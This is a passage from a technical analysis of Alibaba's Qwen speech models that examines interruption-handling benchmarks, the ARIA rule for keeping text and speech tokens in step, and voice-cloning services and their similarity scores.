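Alibaba's next releases were more specialised. Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime came out on 15 July 2026. A preview version had topped Artificial Analysis' conversational dynamics table in May, with a score of 97.8%, according to 智东西's *阿里发实时语音交互模型！毫秒级响应不降智，还能边听边打断* (2026). Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime followed on 23 September, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里千问发布Qwen-Audio-3.1系列语音大模型，全线降价最高达95%* (2026).

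Alibaba did publish FDB scores for these models. The table shows the share of clips each system handled correctly, and the last row shows how long each took to stop speaking. SeedDuplex is ByteDance's full-duplex model.

| Situation | GPT-Realtime-2 | SeedDuplex | Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime | Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause in a real conversation | 96.3% | 87.0% | 89.0% | 94.9% |
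| User has finished | 100% | 94.1% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| Real interruption | 83.5% | 68.0% | 88.0% | 84.5% |
| User's backchannel | 91.8% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| Background speech | 12.0% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 87.0% |
| Side conversation | 13.0% | 5.0% | 82.0% | 96.0% |
| Time to stop when interrupted | 0.38 s | 1.42 s | 1.04 s | 1.12 s |

All four systems usually keep talking when the user says "uh-huh". GPT-Realtime-2 handles such backchannels better than expected from OpenAI's documentation, which describes no exception for them. Perhaps some of the sounds were too short for its detector to register.

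Background speech is much harder. Three of the four systems kept talking in fewer than a third of the clips, so a television in a hotel lobby could interrupt them. Artificial Analysis' version of the test omits both background speech and side conversations, which partly explains Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime-Plus's score of 98.4%. Scoring methods also matter, since Alibaba's own figures for Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime average only about 93% on the four situations that both testers cover.

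Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime largely fixed the problem with background speech, but it missed more real interruptions. It kept talking through 26 of 200 (13.0%), compared with 7 (3.5%) for the previous version. The share of interruptions handled correctly fell by only 3.5 percentage points because other kinds of failure became rarer. Alibaba Cloud acknowledges a similar trade-off for semantic_vad.

Telling a real interruption from noise also takes time. Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime keeps talking for 1.1 seconds after the user breaks in, about three times as long as GPT-Realtime-2. Very fast systems can miss their turn to speak. In clips where the user finishes speaking, the open model in *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) starts its reply after 448 ms, but it takes the turn in only 81.5% of them.

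Per-clip success rates overstate how well a system handles a whole conversation. In Alibaba's test set of conversations with several people present, a system passes a session only if it gets every decision right. Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime made 78% of the individual decisions correctly but passed 8% of the sessions. Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime made 99% correctly and passed 96%. Alibaba ran all these tests itself and reported no confidence intervals, and the paper calls for more testing on real recordings.

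Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, also from September, belongs to the same family as Qwen3.5-Omni. Its known change in handling interruptions is the customer service setting, semantic_vad_ec. Artificial Analysis doesn't list the model.

The newest model, Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, came out as a preview on 30 November. 凤凰网科技 describes a design that puts the user's speech and the model's own speaking state on a single timeline. This lets the model choose its words and their timing together, and correct itself after stopping by mistake or talking over the user.

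The same outlet reports that the model took over in 99.16% of clips where the user had finished, and kept talking through 96.94% of backchannels. These percentages match FDB's clip counts, at 118 of 119 and 95 of 98. The model therefore did no better than Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime on backchannels, and handled three more clips correctly on finished turns. Even at 96.94%, a guest who murmured 20 times during a call would have a 46% chance of accidentally stopping the model at least once, if each murmur carried the same independent risk.

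The larger gain is on interruptions, where the reported score rose from 84.5% to 94.5%. This number comes from a weaker source, *阿里发布全双工语音模型，对AI赛道影响有多大？* (智能生活手册, 2026), which cites Qwen's published results but is labelled as AI-generated. Neither article mentions background speech. 凤凰网科技 also gives an average of 83.65 across ten conversational abilities, so the model is probably much weaker at some of them than the other scores suggest.

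None of these scores can substitute for Qwen3.5-Omni's missing ones. Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime has a separate model that decides when to listen, speak, stop or resume, and Alibaba has not disclosed how Qwen3.5-Omni decides this. Results also change a lot between versions. Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime and its successor, released ten weeks apart, have scores on background speech that differ by 61 percentage points.

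Qwen3.5-Omni might not have a single score, because developers can choose between server_vad and semantic_vad. Anyone with access to the realtime API could run FDB's 98 backchannel clips and 200 interruption clips under each setting. Comparing the results would show how many false stops semantic_vad prevents on the backchannel clips and how many real interruptions it misses on the interruption clips.

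## ARIA: how text and speech are kept in step

The Talker has to start producing speech for a reply while the Thinker is still generating the text. The Talker has to predict words it hasn't received yet if the speech gets ahead of the text, and it has to track its position in a long run of unspoken words if the text gets far ahead.

ARIA is a rule for ordering text and speech tokens so that speech doesn't get ahead of the text. The Qwen team credit it with steadier and more natural speech.

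### Why text and speech drift apart

Each speech token has a fixed duration, about 80 ms in Qwen3.5-Omni. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives the same figure for the earlier model. A text token has no fixed duration, because it can be a long word, part of a word, a digit or a comma. Suppose the reply to the hotel guest has six text tokens and takes 24 speech tokens, or 1.92 seconds, to say. The average is four speech tokens per text token, but "closes" might take six and "at" only two.

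The average also changes with the language and the tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens. If a language's words break into many small pieces, each piece covers little speech. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, the new tokeniser has a vocabulary of 250,000 entries, up from 150,000, and encodes most languages 10–60% more efficiently. A sentence in those languages therefore takes fewer text tokens, and each one covers more speech.

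Some text can't be pronounced correctly without knowing what follows. *SpeakStream* (2025), a paper on generating speech from text as it arrives, notes this problem with words that have more than one pronunciation. For example, "read" in "They read the notice" sounds different depending on whether the next word is "daily" or "yesterday". Numbers are often harder. In "$4.8M", the dollar sign comes first, but a speaker says "dollars" last, and only the final letter shows that the amount is in millions.

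The Qwen team attributes skipped words, wrong pronunciations and unclear readings of numbers to the mismatch in rates between text and speech, but doesn't explain how it causes each fault. Presumably the Talker predicts the wrong sounds when it has too little text, and sometimes skips ahead in the text when it has a long backlog.

### Earlier solutions

The simplest solution is to give the Talker the whole text before it speaks. Early speech systems based on language models did this, but it made them slow to start, according to *CTC-TTS* (2026). In Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the Thinker needs 17.4 ms per text token, so a reply of 100 tokens would add about 1.7 seconds of silence.

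Qwen3-Omni instead used two parallel tracks. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), on a related model that only reads text aloud, describes how this works. Text and speech tokens sit side by side, and as soon as a text token arrives, the model predicts the speech for that step. If one text token enters at each step, all six text tokens of the guest's reply have entered after 480 ms of speech, and the Talker produces the remaining 18 speech tokens with no new text. In a language that needs 30 text tokens for the same 24 speech tokens, the speech should end before the last six text tokens have arrived.

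Another option is to match speech to text in advance. A forced aligner, such as the Montreal Forced Aligner that the Qwen team mention, uses a recording and its transcript to calculate when the speaker says each word. Developers can then arrange the training data so that each piece of text comes just before its speech.

*MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026), a paper on a rival conversational model, uses such timings. The model divides each reply into chunks of equal duration and puts into each chunk the text tokens whose speech starts there, so a chunk of slow speech contains fewer text tokens. It also postpones the speech for the last few text tokens to the next chunk, so that it has a little more of the following text when it pronounces them. This method requires all the training data to be aligned, which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models for Simple Streaming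 Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, argue takes extra computing and is hard to scale. Qwen3.5-Omni's Talker was trained on more than 20 million hours of speech.

Alternating text and speech at a fixed rate removes the need to align them. The audio model in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) produces 6 text tokens, then 12 audio tokens, and repeats. The *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) describes a mode that alternates one text token with one 160 ms step of audio. When the text runs out, both models continue with audio alone.

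Yang and colleagues tested 12 fixed rates, using a small model trained on about 580 hours of English. Their speech tokens last 20 ms, so the best rate for their model wouldn't suit Qwen's. The table shows the percentage of words a speech recogniser got wrong when the model read new sentences in a voice from a sample recording:

| Speech tokens per text token | 1 text token at a time | 3 at a time | 6 at a time | 12 at a time |
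| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.61 | 5.26 | 5.86 | 5.96 |
| 3 | 4.53 | 4.75 | 5.38 | 5.58 |
| 4 | 6.86 | 5.20 | 8.90 | 5.19 |

With the whole text available from the start, the same model scored 4.16, so its score was only a little worse at the best fixed rate. At four speech tokens per text token, the results are erratic and sometimes much worse. Yang and colleagues found that speech came before its own text mainly near the start of a sequence, when the blocks of text were small and the rate was high. ARIA is meant to prevent speech from getting ahead of its text in this way. The good score in the bottom right corner is probably misleading, because many test sentences were short enough for the model to receive all their text within two blocks.

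A low fixed rate also keeps speech from getting ahead of the text, and LFM2's developers chose theirs partly for that reason. But a rate low enough for every language will be lower than most sentences need, so the text will often get far ahead of the speech.

### The rule

ARIA replaces the single fixed rate with a limit that depends on the item, meaning one complete piece of text and its speech. Let *T* and *S* be the numbers of text and speech tokens in the whole item, and let *t* and *s* be the numbers in any opening stretch of the sequence. The rule is

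*s* / *t* ≤ *S* / *T*.

This rearranges to *s* / *S* ≤ *t* / *T*, so when the Talker has received half of the text, it can have produced at most half of the speech.

For the guest's reply, *T* = 6 and *S* = 24, so the limit is four speech tokens for each text token received so far. The table compares this with a fixed rate of six:

| Text tokens received | Most speech tokens under ARIA | Speech tokens at a fixed rate of six | Text tokens that the fixed-rate speech covers |
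| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 6 |

After three text tokens, the fixed rate requires enough speech to cover 4.5 text tokens, so the Talker has to pronounce words it hasn't received yet. After four, it has to have finished the sentence, even though two text tokens are still to come.

The ratio doesn't have to be a whole number. If the reply had seven text tokens, the limit would be 24/7, or about 3.43. A Talker that generated speech tokens as early as the rule allowed would produce 3, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 and 4 of them after successive text tokens. ARIA would then amount to a fixed rate set separately for each item.

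The Talker can also wait for more text. Another text token increases *t* but not *s*, so *s* / *t* falls and a sequence that obeyed the rule still does. The rule even allows all the text to come before any speech. The Qwen team present this as an advantage, because the Talker can receive any amount of text first and then continue with coherent speech.

The rule doesn't stop text from getting too far ahead or guarantee a quick start. For six text tokens and 24 speech tokens, it permits 23,751 of the 593,775 possible orders, or one in 25. The Qwen team don't explain how they choose among the permitted orders.

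The rule also relies on an average, so speech can still get ahead of its text if an item speeds up or slows down. Suppose the guest's reply starts with three short words of two speech tokens each and ends with three digits of six each, which still totals 24. After the three short words, the rule allows 12 speech tokens, but those words use only six. The Talker could therefore have to pronounce the whole first digit before receiving its text.

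If the digits come first, the rule is stricter than necessary. They need 18 speech tokens, but the Talker can produce only 12 before it receives more text. This does little harm because text arrives quickly. The rule gives the least protection when a number comes at the end of a sentence, even though garbled numbers are one of the faults it is meant to reduce. The Qwen team may have dealt with this by keeping the text further ahead than the rule requires. *MiniCPM-o 4.5*'s method handles the problem directly because it uses the timing of each token.

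### Following a limit that isn't known yet

The Talker can't calculate *S* / *T* during a live reply, because *S* isn't final until the Talker finishes speaking and *T* isn't final until the Thinker finishes writing. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* doesn't explain how the model solves this problem.

The rule probably applies to the training data. For a finished recording and its transcript, the Qwen team can count both kinds of token and arrange them in an order that obeys the rule. After enough examples, the Talker would learn when to produce speech and when to take in more text. The technical report's phrase "item-level global ratio" fits this reading, since "item" is a natural word for one training example. *Uni-Stream* (2026) describes a similar method. During training, an aligner determines where each chunk of speech ends, and in use the model predicts those boundaries itself.

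If this reading is right, nothing enforces the limit during a conversation, and the model could break it when the speech is unlike its training data. For example, speaking at half speed would double *S* and raise the ratio for the guest's reply from four to eight.

Alternatively, the server might estimate a ratio in advance, perhaps from the language and the voice, and enforce it as the model speaks. This reading fits slightly better with the technical report's statement that ARIA aligns text and speech "during streaming decoding". But if the estimate were too high, speech would get ahead of the text again, which makes this design less attractive.

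In either case, the Talker shouldn't often run short of text. In Plus, it can produce 67 speech tokens per second, which would use about 17 text tokens at four speech tokens per text token. The Thinker generates 57 text tokens in the same time. Waiting for five extra text tokens would take about 87 ms, so the Talker can use several words of upcoming text with only a modest delay.

The Qwen team say ARIA has minimal impact on latency and removes some of the work of coordinating two tracks. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* gives a first-packet latency of 234 ms for Qwen3-Omni, which is higher than The Decoder's figure for that model and almost identical to Flash's 235 ms. The similarity to Flash is consistent with ARIA having a small impact, but the two models differ in size and probably ran on different hardware.

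### Does it reduce errors?

The Qwen team published no test comparing two versions of the Talker that differed only in whether they used ARIA, which would be the direct way to measure its effect. They also published no counts of skipped words or misread numbers.

The most relevant published results are on SEED-TTS, a test that shares its name with a speech system from ByteDance. The model receives a short voice sample and a text, and reads the text in that voice. A speech recogniser then transcribes the result, and the score is the percentage of errors in the transcript, counted in characters for Chinese and in words for English. Here are some of the scores:

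| Speech | Chinese errors | English errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 0.99% | 1.26% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.07% | 1.39% |
| Qwen3-TTS (best version) | 0.77% | 1.24% |
| CosyVoice 3 | 0.71% | 1.45% |
| Human recordings | 1.26% | 2.14% |

Qwen3.5-Omni made eight fewer errors per 10,000 Chinese characters and 13 fewer per 10,000 English words than its predecessor. ARIA may have contributed, but the model's size, tokeniser, data and training also changed. The Qwen team attribute the SEED-TTS results to pretraining and reinforcement learning, and their discussion of those results doesn't mention ARIA.

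Either reinforcement learning or more data could easily account for the improvement. According to the same team's table, reinforcement learning cut the errors of ByteDance's Seed-TTS from 1.11% to 1.00% in Chinese and from 2.24% to 1.94% in English, a larger gain than that from Qwen3-Omni to Qwen3.5-Omni. More data can also help. *TASTE2* describes some developers as overcoming the difficulty of mixing text and speech by training on very large amounts of data, such as the 13 million hours of audio used for Kimi-Audio. Qwen3.5-Omni made fewer errors than Qwen3-Omni in all ten languages for which the team tested both, but the same objections apply.

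Qwen3-TTS, which uses two parallel tracks, beat Qwen3.5-Omni in both languages. It came out two months earlier, was trained on a little over 5 million hours of speech and has only 1.7 billion parameters in its best version. The Qwen team left it out of the table in which they credit Qwen3.5-Omni with the best English score. The comparison shows that a model with parallel tracks can be just as accurate on this test, but it doesn't show that ARIA does harm, because Qwen3-TTS is a specialist that only has to read text aloud.

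CosyVoice 3, another of Alibaba's speech models, also does better in Chinese, but its scores vary a lot. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists a version with 1.12% errors in Chinese and 2.21% in English. Live generation also matters, since a streaming version scored 1.68% in English in *X2Streaming-TTS* (2026). The Qwen team don't specify whether Qwen3.5-Omni received each SEED-TTS text whole or piece by piece. If it had the whole text in advance, the test didn't cover the situation ARIA was designed for.

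Low error rates on SEED-TTS are also hard to interpret. Most of these systems make fewer apparent errors than the human recordings, so some of the remaining errors are probably the speech recogniser's. Xiang and colleagues found that pushing their own model's error rate lower consistently made its speech less natural and expressive. A lower error rate is therefore weak evidence that ARIA makes speech more natural.

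Xiang and colleagues also ran two tests that are closer to the faults the Qwen team describe. One has 1,375 items with numbers, sums of money, abbreviations, codes or formulas, including the "$4.8M" example. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares a transcript of the speech with a list of acceptable readings. In the other test, the system reads a long passage in one go, typically for 1.5 to 3 minutes. The English results show how little SEED-TTS reveals about either ability:

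| System | SEED-TTS errors | Difficult items read correctly | Errors in long passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-TTS | 1.24% | 60.5% | 4.81% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 1.26% | None | None |
| dots.tts | 1.30% | 46.9% | 29.17% |
| LongCat-AudioDiT | 1.50% | 7.4% | Too high to compare |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | 1.54% | 65.7% | 5.00% |
| VoxCPM2 | 1.84% | 48.6% | 3.20% |

LongCat-AudioDiT has a good SEED-TTS score but misreads over 90% of the difficult items. dots.tts scores nearly the same as Qwen3.5-Omni on SEED-TTS but gets more than a quarter of the words wrong in long passages. Even the best system misreads about a fifth of the English numbers, dates and times. Xiang and colleagues included Qwen3.5-Omni in their SEED-TTS comparison but not in these two tests, so it is unclear whether ARIA has fixed the problem with numbers.

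Outsiders can't retrain Qwen3.5-Omni without ARIA because they don't have the weights, but they could try ARIA's rule on a small model. Yang and colleagues used one with only 162 million parameters, and their 12 fixed rates would provide a comparison.

No later paper appears to have done this, and other developers show little sign of having adopted ARIA. *XBot-Omni* (2026), a paper on a model for robots, bases its Talker on Qwen3.5-Omni's, but its account of how the Talker generates speech covers the network and the codebooks without mentioning ARIA. *Uni-Stream*, from October, considers two ways of interleaving text with generated speech, a fixed rate and time alignment, neither of which is ARIA's method.

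## Voice cloning: how a short sample becomes the model's voice

A hotel that wants callers to hear its head receptionist's voice at any hour can record her for about 15 seconds and send the recording to Alibaba. It receives a voice that Qwen3.5-Omni can use in its next conversation.

The Qwen team published scores for voice cloning, though not for interruptions. Software computed all of the scores, and by those measures cloned voices are clear in many languages and similar to the originals. Nobody appears to have published a test in which people judged whether a Qwen3.5-Omni clone sounds like the original speaker.

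### Cloning and its alternatives

The simplest way to give a speech model a voice is to choose a ready-made one, such as Tina, Qwen3.5-Omni's default.

A supplier can also fine-tune a model on one speaker, training it further on that person's recordings until its weights encode the voice. The last stage of the Talker's training was a light version of this, and the Qwen team probably made the ready-made voices that way. Fine-tuning needs more recordings than cloning does, and a separate training run for each speaker. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, describes a less demanding variant that leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the list of numbers representing the speaker.

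Voice design requires no recording. The user describes a voice, such as a warm, middle-aged woman who talks a little fast, and the model generates one to match. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* lists this among that model's features. A description can't reproduce a particular person's voice, such as that of the hotel's receptionist. Qwen3.5-Omni's Talker can also take a description, but Alibaba's cloning service requires a recording.

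Zero-shot cloning copies a person's voice from a short sample without further training. MiniMax's developers say "zero-shot" only when the model receives just the recording, and "one-shot" when it also receives a transcript of the recording as an example. The Qwen team don't make this distinction.

### Speaker embeddings and voice prompts

Voice cloning conventionally uses a speaker embedding, a single list of numbers that summarises the voice. A separate network computes the list from a recording of any length. Its developers train it to produce similar lists for recordings of the same person and different lists for recordings of different people. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a study of how people recognise voices, compared six such networks, whose lists contain between 192 and 512 numbers. The speech model receives the list along with the text and generates speech in a matching voice.

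An embedding is compact and doesn't require a transcript. Because it has no time axis, it can capture how deep or breathy the receptionist's voice is overall, but not where she paused or which word she stressed.

Qwen3.5-Omni instead describes the voice in the Talker's system prompt, which can hold words and speech tokens. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* doesn't explain the process in detail, but cloning probably works like this:

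1. The model's audio tokeniser turns the sample into speech tokens. At 80 ms per slice, 15 seconds of speech becomes about 188 slices, each with several numbers.
2. The server puts these tokens into the Talker's prompt, before the conversation starts.
3. The Talker predicts each new speech token from everything that came before it, including the prompt. Its training data contained many examples of a voice sample followed by more speech from the same person, so it continues in the voice of the sample.

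Cloning a voice from a short sample resembles the way a language model continues a letter in the style of its opening paragraphs. The weights stay the same, so one copy of the model can speak in different voices for thousands of customers.

The Qwen team argue that a prompt gives "substantially finer-grained control" than an embedding, but they published no comparison of the two. Tests on other models have given mixed results. MiniMax's developers trained three versions of a model on Chinese speech, which differed in how they received the voice, and ran two of them both with and without a prompt:

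| What the model receives | Errors | SIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding from an existing speaker-recognition network | 1.40% | 0.746 |
| The same embedding plus the sample as a prompt | 1.70% | 0.744 |
| Embedding from a network trained together with the model | 1.25% | 0.730 |
| The same embedding plus the sample as a prompt | 1.24% | 0.746 |
| The sample as a prompt only | 1.21% | 0.726 |

The prompt alone gave the clearest speech but the lowest similarity, though all the similarity scores are close. The embedding may also have unfairly raised the SIM scores in the top two rows, because SIM itself relies on a speaker-recognition network.

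Qwen3-TTS, Alibaba's model for reading text aloud, can use either method. Its developers say that a sample with a transcript preserves prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech, better than an embedding does. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) tested this independently on English recordings of audiobooks, meetings, acted emotion and air traffic control. On the audiobooks, the sample with a transcript matched the speaker much better, scoring 80.2 out of 100 against 61.5 for the embedding. But the embedding had the better prosody score on all four kinds of recording.

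These findings may not conflict. Baroudi and colleagues compared each clone with a recording of the same person saying the same new sentence. A clone could faithfully copy the rhythm of the sample and still get the rhythm of the new sentence wrong. If Qwen3.5-Omni behaves the same way, a clone made from a receptionist's slow, formal welcome might sound slow and formal when it should sound apologetic. But the Talker also receives context from the Thinker, which could correct some of this.

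Prompts that include a transcript are also vulnerable to errors in it. When Baroudi and colleagues replaced one word of the sample's transcript with a wrong one, the share of clips that seemed to contain repeated, skipped or invented words rose from 1.1% to 14.4%. The share was 65% for three-word transcripts and below 20% for those longer than eight words. Some Qwen3-TTS clips contained the wrong word, usually near the beginning.

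### Making a voice through Alibaba's service

By 21 April, three weeks after the launch, developers had instructions for cloning a voice, in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen Voice Cloning API Reference*. The sample has to meet these requirements:

- Alibaba recommends 10 to 20 seconds and accepts at most 60.
- At least 3 seconds must be clear, continuous speech with no background sound. Pauses in the rest can last up to 2 seconds.
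- The recording should contain only one person, speaking normally, without music or singing.
- The file must be mono, smaller than 10 MB, and have at least 24,000 samples per second.

If the hotel includes a transcript, the server compares it with the recording and rejects the sample when the two differ too much. This check might miss a single wrong word, but people say roughly 25 to 50 words in 10 to 20 seconds, so one mistake should do much less damage than in a three-word sample. Alibaba doesn't specify whether the transcript goes into the Talker's prompt or is only used for this check.

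The server then returns a name for the new voice, "instantly" according to Qwen Cloud, another of Alibaba's sites for developers. When the hotel's program opens a live conversation, it supplies this name instead of the name of a ready-made voice.

The hotel has to choose a model before creating the voice, since a voice created for Plus doesn't work with Flash. This is a little surprising if the stored voice is just a sequence of speech tokens, because the Qwen team describe a single audio tokeniser for Qwen3.5-Omni. Alibaba Cloud's *声音复刻API参考*, the newer Chinese version of the instructions, describes cloning as feature extraction by a large model, which could also mean an embedding. The service may therefore work somewhat differently from the system described in the technical report, or the restriction may be purely administrative.

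Creating a voice costs $0.01, or 0.01 yuan in the Chinese price list, and the first 1,000 are free if the customer makes them within 90 days of signing up. The hotel can therefore afford to try several recordings and keep the best. Each account can have up to 1,000 voices, and Alibaba deletes any that go unused for a year. Conversations in a cloned voice cost extra, based on the number of tokens. According to the Chinese instructions, cloned voices also work in the other API, which responds to finished recordings.

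The quality of the recording affects the clone. Alibaba Cloud's *Recording guide* suggests recording in a small room with the windows shut, the curtains drawn and the air conditioning off, with the microphone 10 cm from the mouth. It advises speaking in full sentences, because "hello" contains too little information about the voice, and with some feeling, because a monotone makes the clone less natural. It also recommends words that suit the job, so a sample for a receptionist's voice should contain things a receptionist would say. This makes sense because a prompt-based system can copy a manner of speaking as well as the sound of a voice.

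The model may also copy hum and echo from the sample. Xiang and colleagues tested several models on real recordings with noise or echo. Qwen3-TTS had a SIM of 0.656 with noisy samples and 0.634 with echoing ones, while Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, which they had designed to cope with poor samples, scored 0.761 and 0.741. They didn't report a result for Qwen3.5-Omni.

The sample can be in any of the 29 languages the model speaks or in ten regional varieties of Chinese. Of those ten, the model speaks only Sichuanese and the dialects of Tianjin and Shaanxi. If a receptionist records her sample in the Henan dialect, her clone would presumably speak standard Mandarin and lose part of what makes her recognisable. Cloning systems may also have trouble with accents more generally. In *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026), a listening study of several cloning systems,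 people rated clones of accented Mandarin speakers as less similar to the original voices than clones of standard Mandarin speakers were to theirs.

### What speaker similarity measures

SIM, the usual score for how well a clone matches its original, is based on speaker embeddings. The tester computes one embedding, *a*, for the original voice and another, *b*, for the clone. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

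SIM = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|).

For example, if the embeddings had only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score would be (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction.

*MiniMax-Speech* reports a similarity score of 0.98 between original recordings and versions that MiniMax's developers had compressed and reconstructed. Two different recordings of the same person scored much lower, averaging 0.750 in Chinese and 0.730 in English, because people sound different from one occasion to the next and microphones and rooms vary.

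Some clones score higher for similarity to the sample than a second recording of the real person does. The clone imitates that particular sample, perhaps including the speaker's mood and the sound of the room, while the second recording is of a different sentence on a different day. A higher score therefore doesn't mean that the clone is a better likeness of the person.

SIM relies on a network trained to tell speakers apart, not on human listeners. That network may give little weight to things a colleague would notice immediately, such as the receptionist's habit of drawing out the word "well".

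### Results in 29 languages

To test voice cloning in 20 languages, the Qwen team used a public test set from MiniMax. It has one male and one female voice per language, and the clone of each voice reads 50 sentences. The table shows some of the results. Error rates are the percentage of words (or characters) that a speech recogniser got wrong. ElevenLabs is an AI voice company.

| Language | Qwen SIM | MiniMax SIM | ElevenLabs SIM | Qwen errors | MiniMax errors | ElevenLabs errors |
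| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.833 | 0.756 | 0.613 | 0.63% | 2.16% | 2.34% |
| Chinese | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.677 | 0.70% | 2.25% | 16.03% |
| French | 0.730 | 0.628 | 0.535 | 2.43% | 4.10% | 5.22% |
| Korean | 0.747 | 0.776 | 0.700 | 1.46% | 1.75% | 1.87% |
| Turkish | 0.747 | 0.779 | 0.596 | 0.94% | 1.52% | 0.70% |
| Vietnamese | 0.767 | 0.743 | 0.369 | 1.14% | 0.88% | 73.42% |

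Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus has the highest SIM in 15 of the 20 languages, and MiniMax leads in the other five: Portuguese, Korean, Thai, Turkish and Hindi. Qwen's lead over MiniMax is 0.077 in English, one of its best results, but averages only 0.022 across all 20 languages (0.785 against 0.763). With just two voices per language, a small lead could easily come from the choice of speakers.

The rivals' scores are also old. They almost exactly match those in MiniMax's May 2025 paper, so the Qwen team seems to have copied them rather than run the systems again. The team was therefore comparing its new model with systems at least ten months old.

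Three of the 80 copied figures differ from the originals, all for ElevenLabs. Its English error rate is 2.339% in MiniMax's paper but 0.756% in the Qwen team's table. The second number is probably a copying mistake, because it is identical to MiniMax's English SIM. None of the three differences changes which system ranks first, but the one in the English error rate moves ElevenLabs from third to second in that language.

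The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives Qwen3.5-Omni the lowest word error rate (WER), a measure of intelligibility, in 22 of 29 languages, "outperforming the comparison systems by a clear margin in most cases". Only 13 of those are wins over MiniMax and ElevenLabs. In the other nine, which include Swedish, Hebrew and Persian, the Qwen team compared the clones only with the original human recordings.

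As on SEED-TTS, the synthetic speech had fewer apparent errors than the human recordings, probably because it was cleaner and so easier for the recogniser to transcribe. In Hebrew, for example, the recogniser got 16.2% of the words wrong in the human recordings and 7.9% in the cloned speech. These results show that the clones are intelligible in nine more languages, but a fair summary of the comparison with rivals would be 13 of 20. The Qwen team also give SIM scores for the nine languages, from 0.760 to 0.870, but no scores for a rival or a second human recording to compare them with.

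They published no SIM scores for SEED-TTS.

### Speaking a language that isn't in the sample

The receptionist may speak only Chinese, while the guest on the line speaks only Korean. In cross-language cloning, the model speaks Korean in her voice. The Qwen team tested this in 12 directions between Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. Here are four of them, with the percentage of errors (words for English, characters for the other languages):

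| Sample → speech | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Qwen3-Omni | CosyVoice 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese → Korean | 4.03% | 5.13% | 14.4% |
| Chinese → English | 2.18% | 2.76% | 2.98% |
| English → Japanese | 5.12% | 7.53% | 6.80% |
| Japanese → Chinese | 3.55% | 3.32% | 3.05% |

The Qwen team claim the best result in 10 of the 12 language directions, but their table shows the best result in 11, all but Japanese to Chinese. They highlight Chinese to Korean, where Qwen3.5-Omni made 72% fewer errors than CosyVoice 3. Its predecessor, Qwen3-Omni, had already achieved about nine-tenths of that improvement, and Qwen3.5-Omni made 21% fewer errors than Qwen3-Omni.

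The larger limitation is that this test measured only errors, so a model could get a perfect score by speaking flawless Korean in somebody else's voice. Cloned voices do seem to change when they speak another language. In MiniMax's tests, clones of Chinese voices had a SIM of 0.780 when they spoke Chinese, but between 0.554 (Finnish) and 0.729 (Thai) when they spoke seven other languages. Adding the sample and its transcript as a prompt raised both the similarity and the error rate in all seven, with errors in Finnish rising from 4.5% to 8.1%. MiniMax attributes this kind of problem to the mismatch between the language of the prompt and the language of the new speech. Qwen3.5-Omni also relies on a prompt, and its low error rates suggest that it handles the mismatch well, but it is unclear how closely its clones resemble the original speaker in another language.

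Foreign accents are another possible problem that the error rate wouldn't necessarily reveal, because a speech recogniser can transcribe accented speech correctly. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), the technical report on the successor model, describes a new training step to reduce foreign accents, which the Qwen team blame on training data in a single language. The team presumably added this step because earlier versions of the Talker had foreign accents.

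### Fine-tuned voices

The Qwen team also fine-tuned a version of the model on a speaker's recordings in one language, then tested it in all 29 languages. They compared its error rates with those of ready-made voices from four other companies. This comparison is more recent than the one for cloning, since the team ran the rival systems in March 2026.

Qwen3.5-Omni had the lowest error rate in 10 of the 29 languages, followed by ElevenLabs with eight, MiniMax with five, Google with four and OpenAI with two. In Korean, Qwen's error rate was 1.31%, while every rival's was at least 3.6%. In Chinese it barely beat MiniMax, 0.785% to 0.786%, and in Danish it had the highest error rate of the five systems, at 7.18%.

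In 19 of the 29 languages, the voice that the model was fine-tuned on had a higher error rate than voices cloned from a few seconds of sound. In Danish it made about twice as many errors. This is probably because the clones mostly copied people speaking their own language, while the fine-tuned speaker had to manage 28 foreign ones. The comparison is therefore of little use in deciding which method is better for a receptionist who speaks only the language of her recordings. The Qwen team credit fine-tuning with more natural, expressive speech and a faithful copy of the speaker, but they published no SIM scores or listening tests for these voices.

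### Do people hear the same person?

The best evidence on how far to trust similarity scores comes from Tang and Groh, who played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same speaker. The recordings featured 100 American public figures, and the clones came from Sonic 3, a commercial system from Cartesia, not from a Qwen model.

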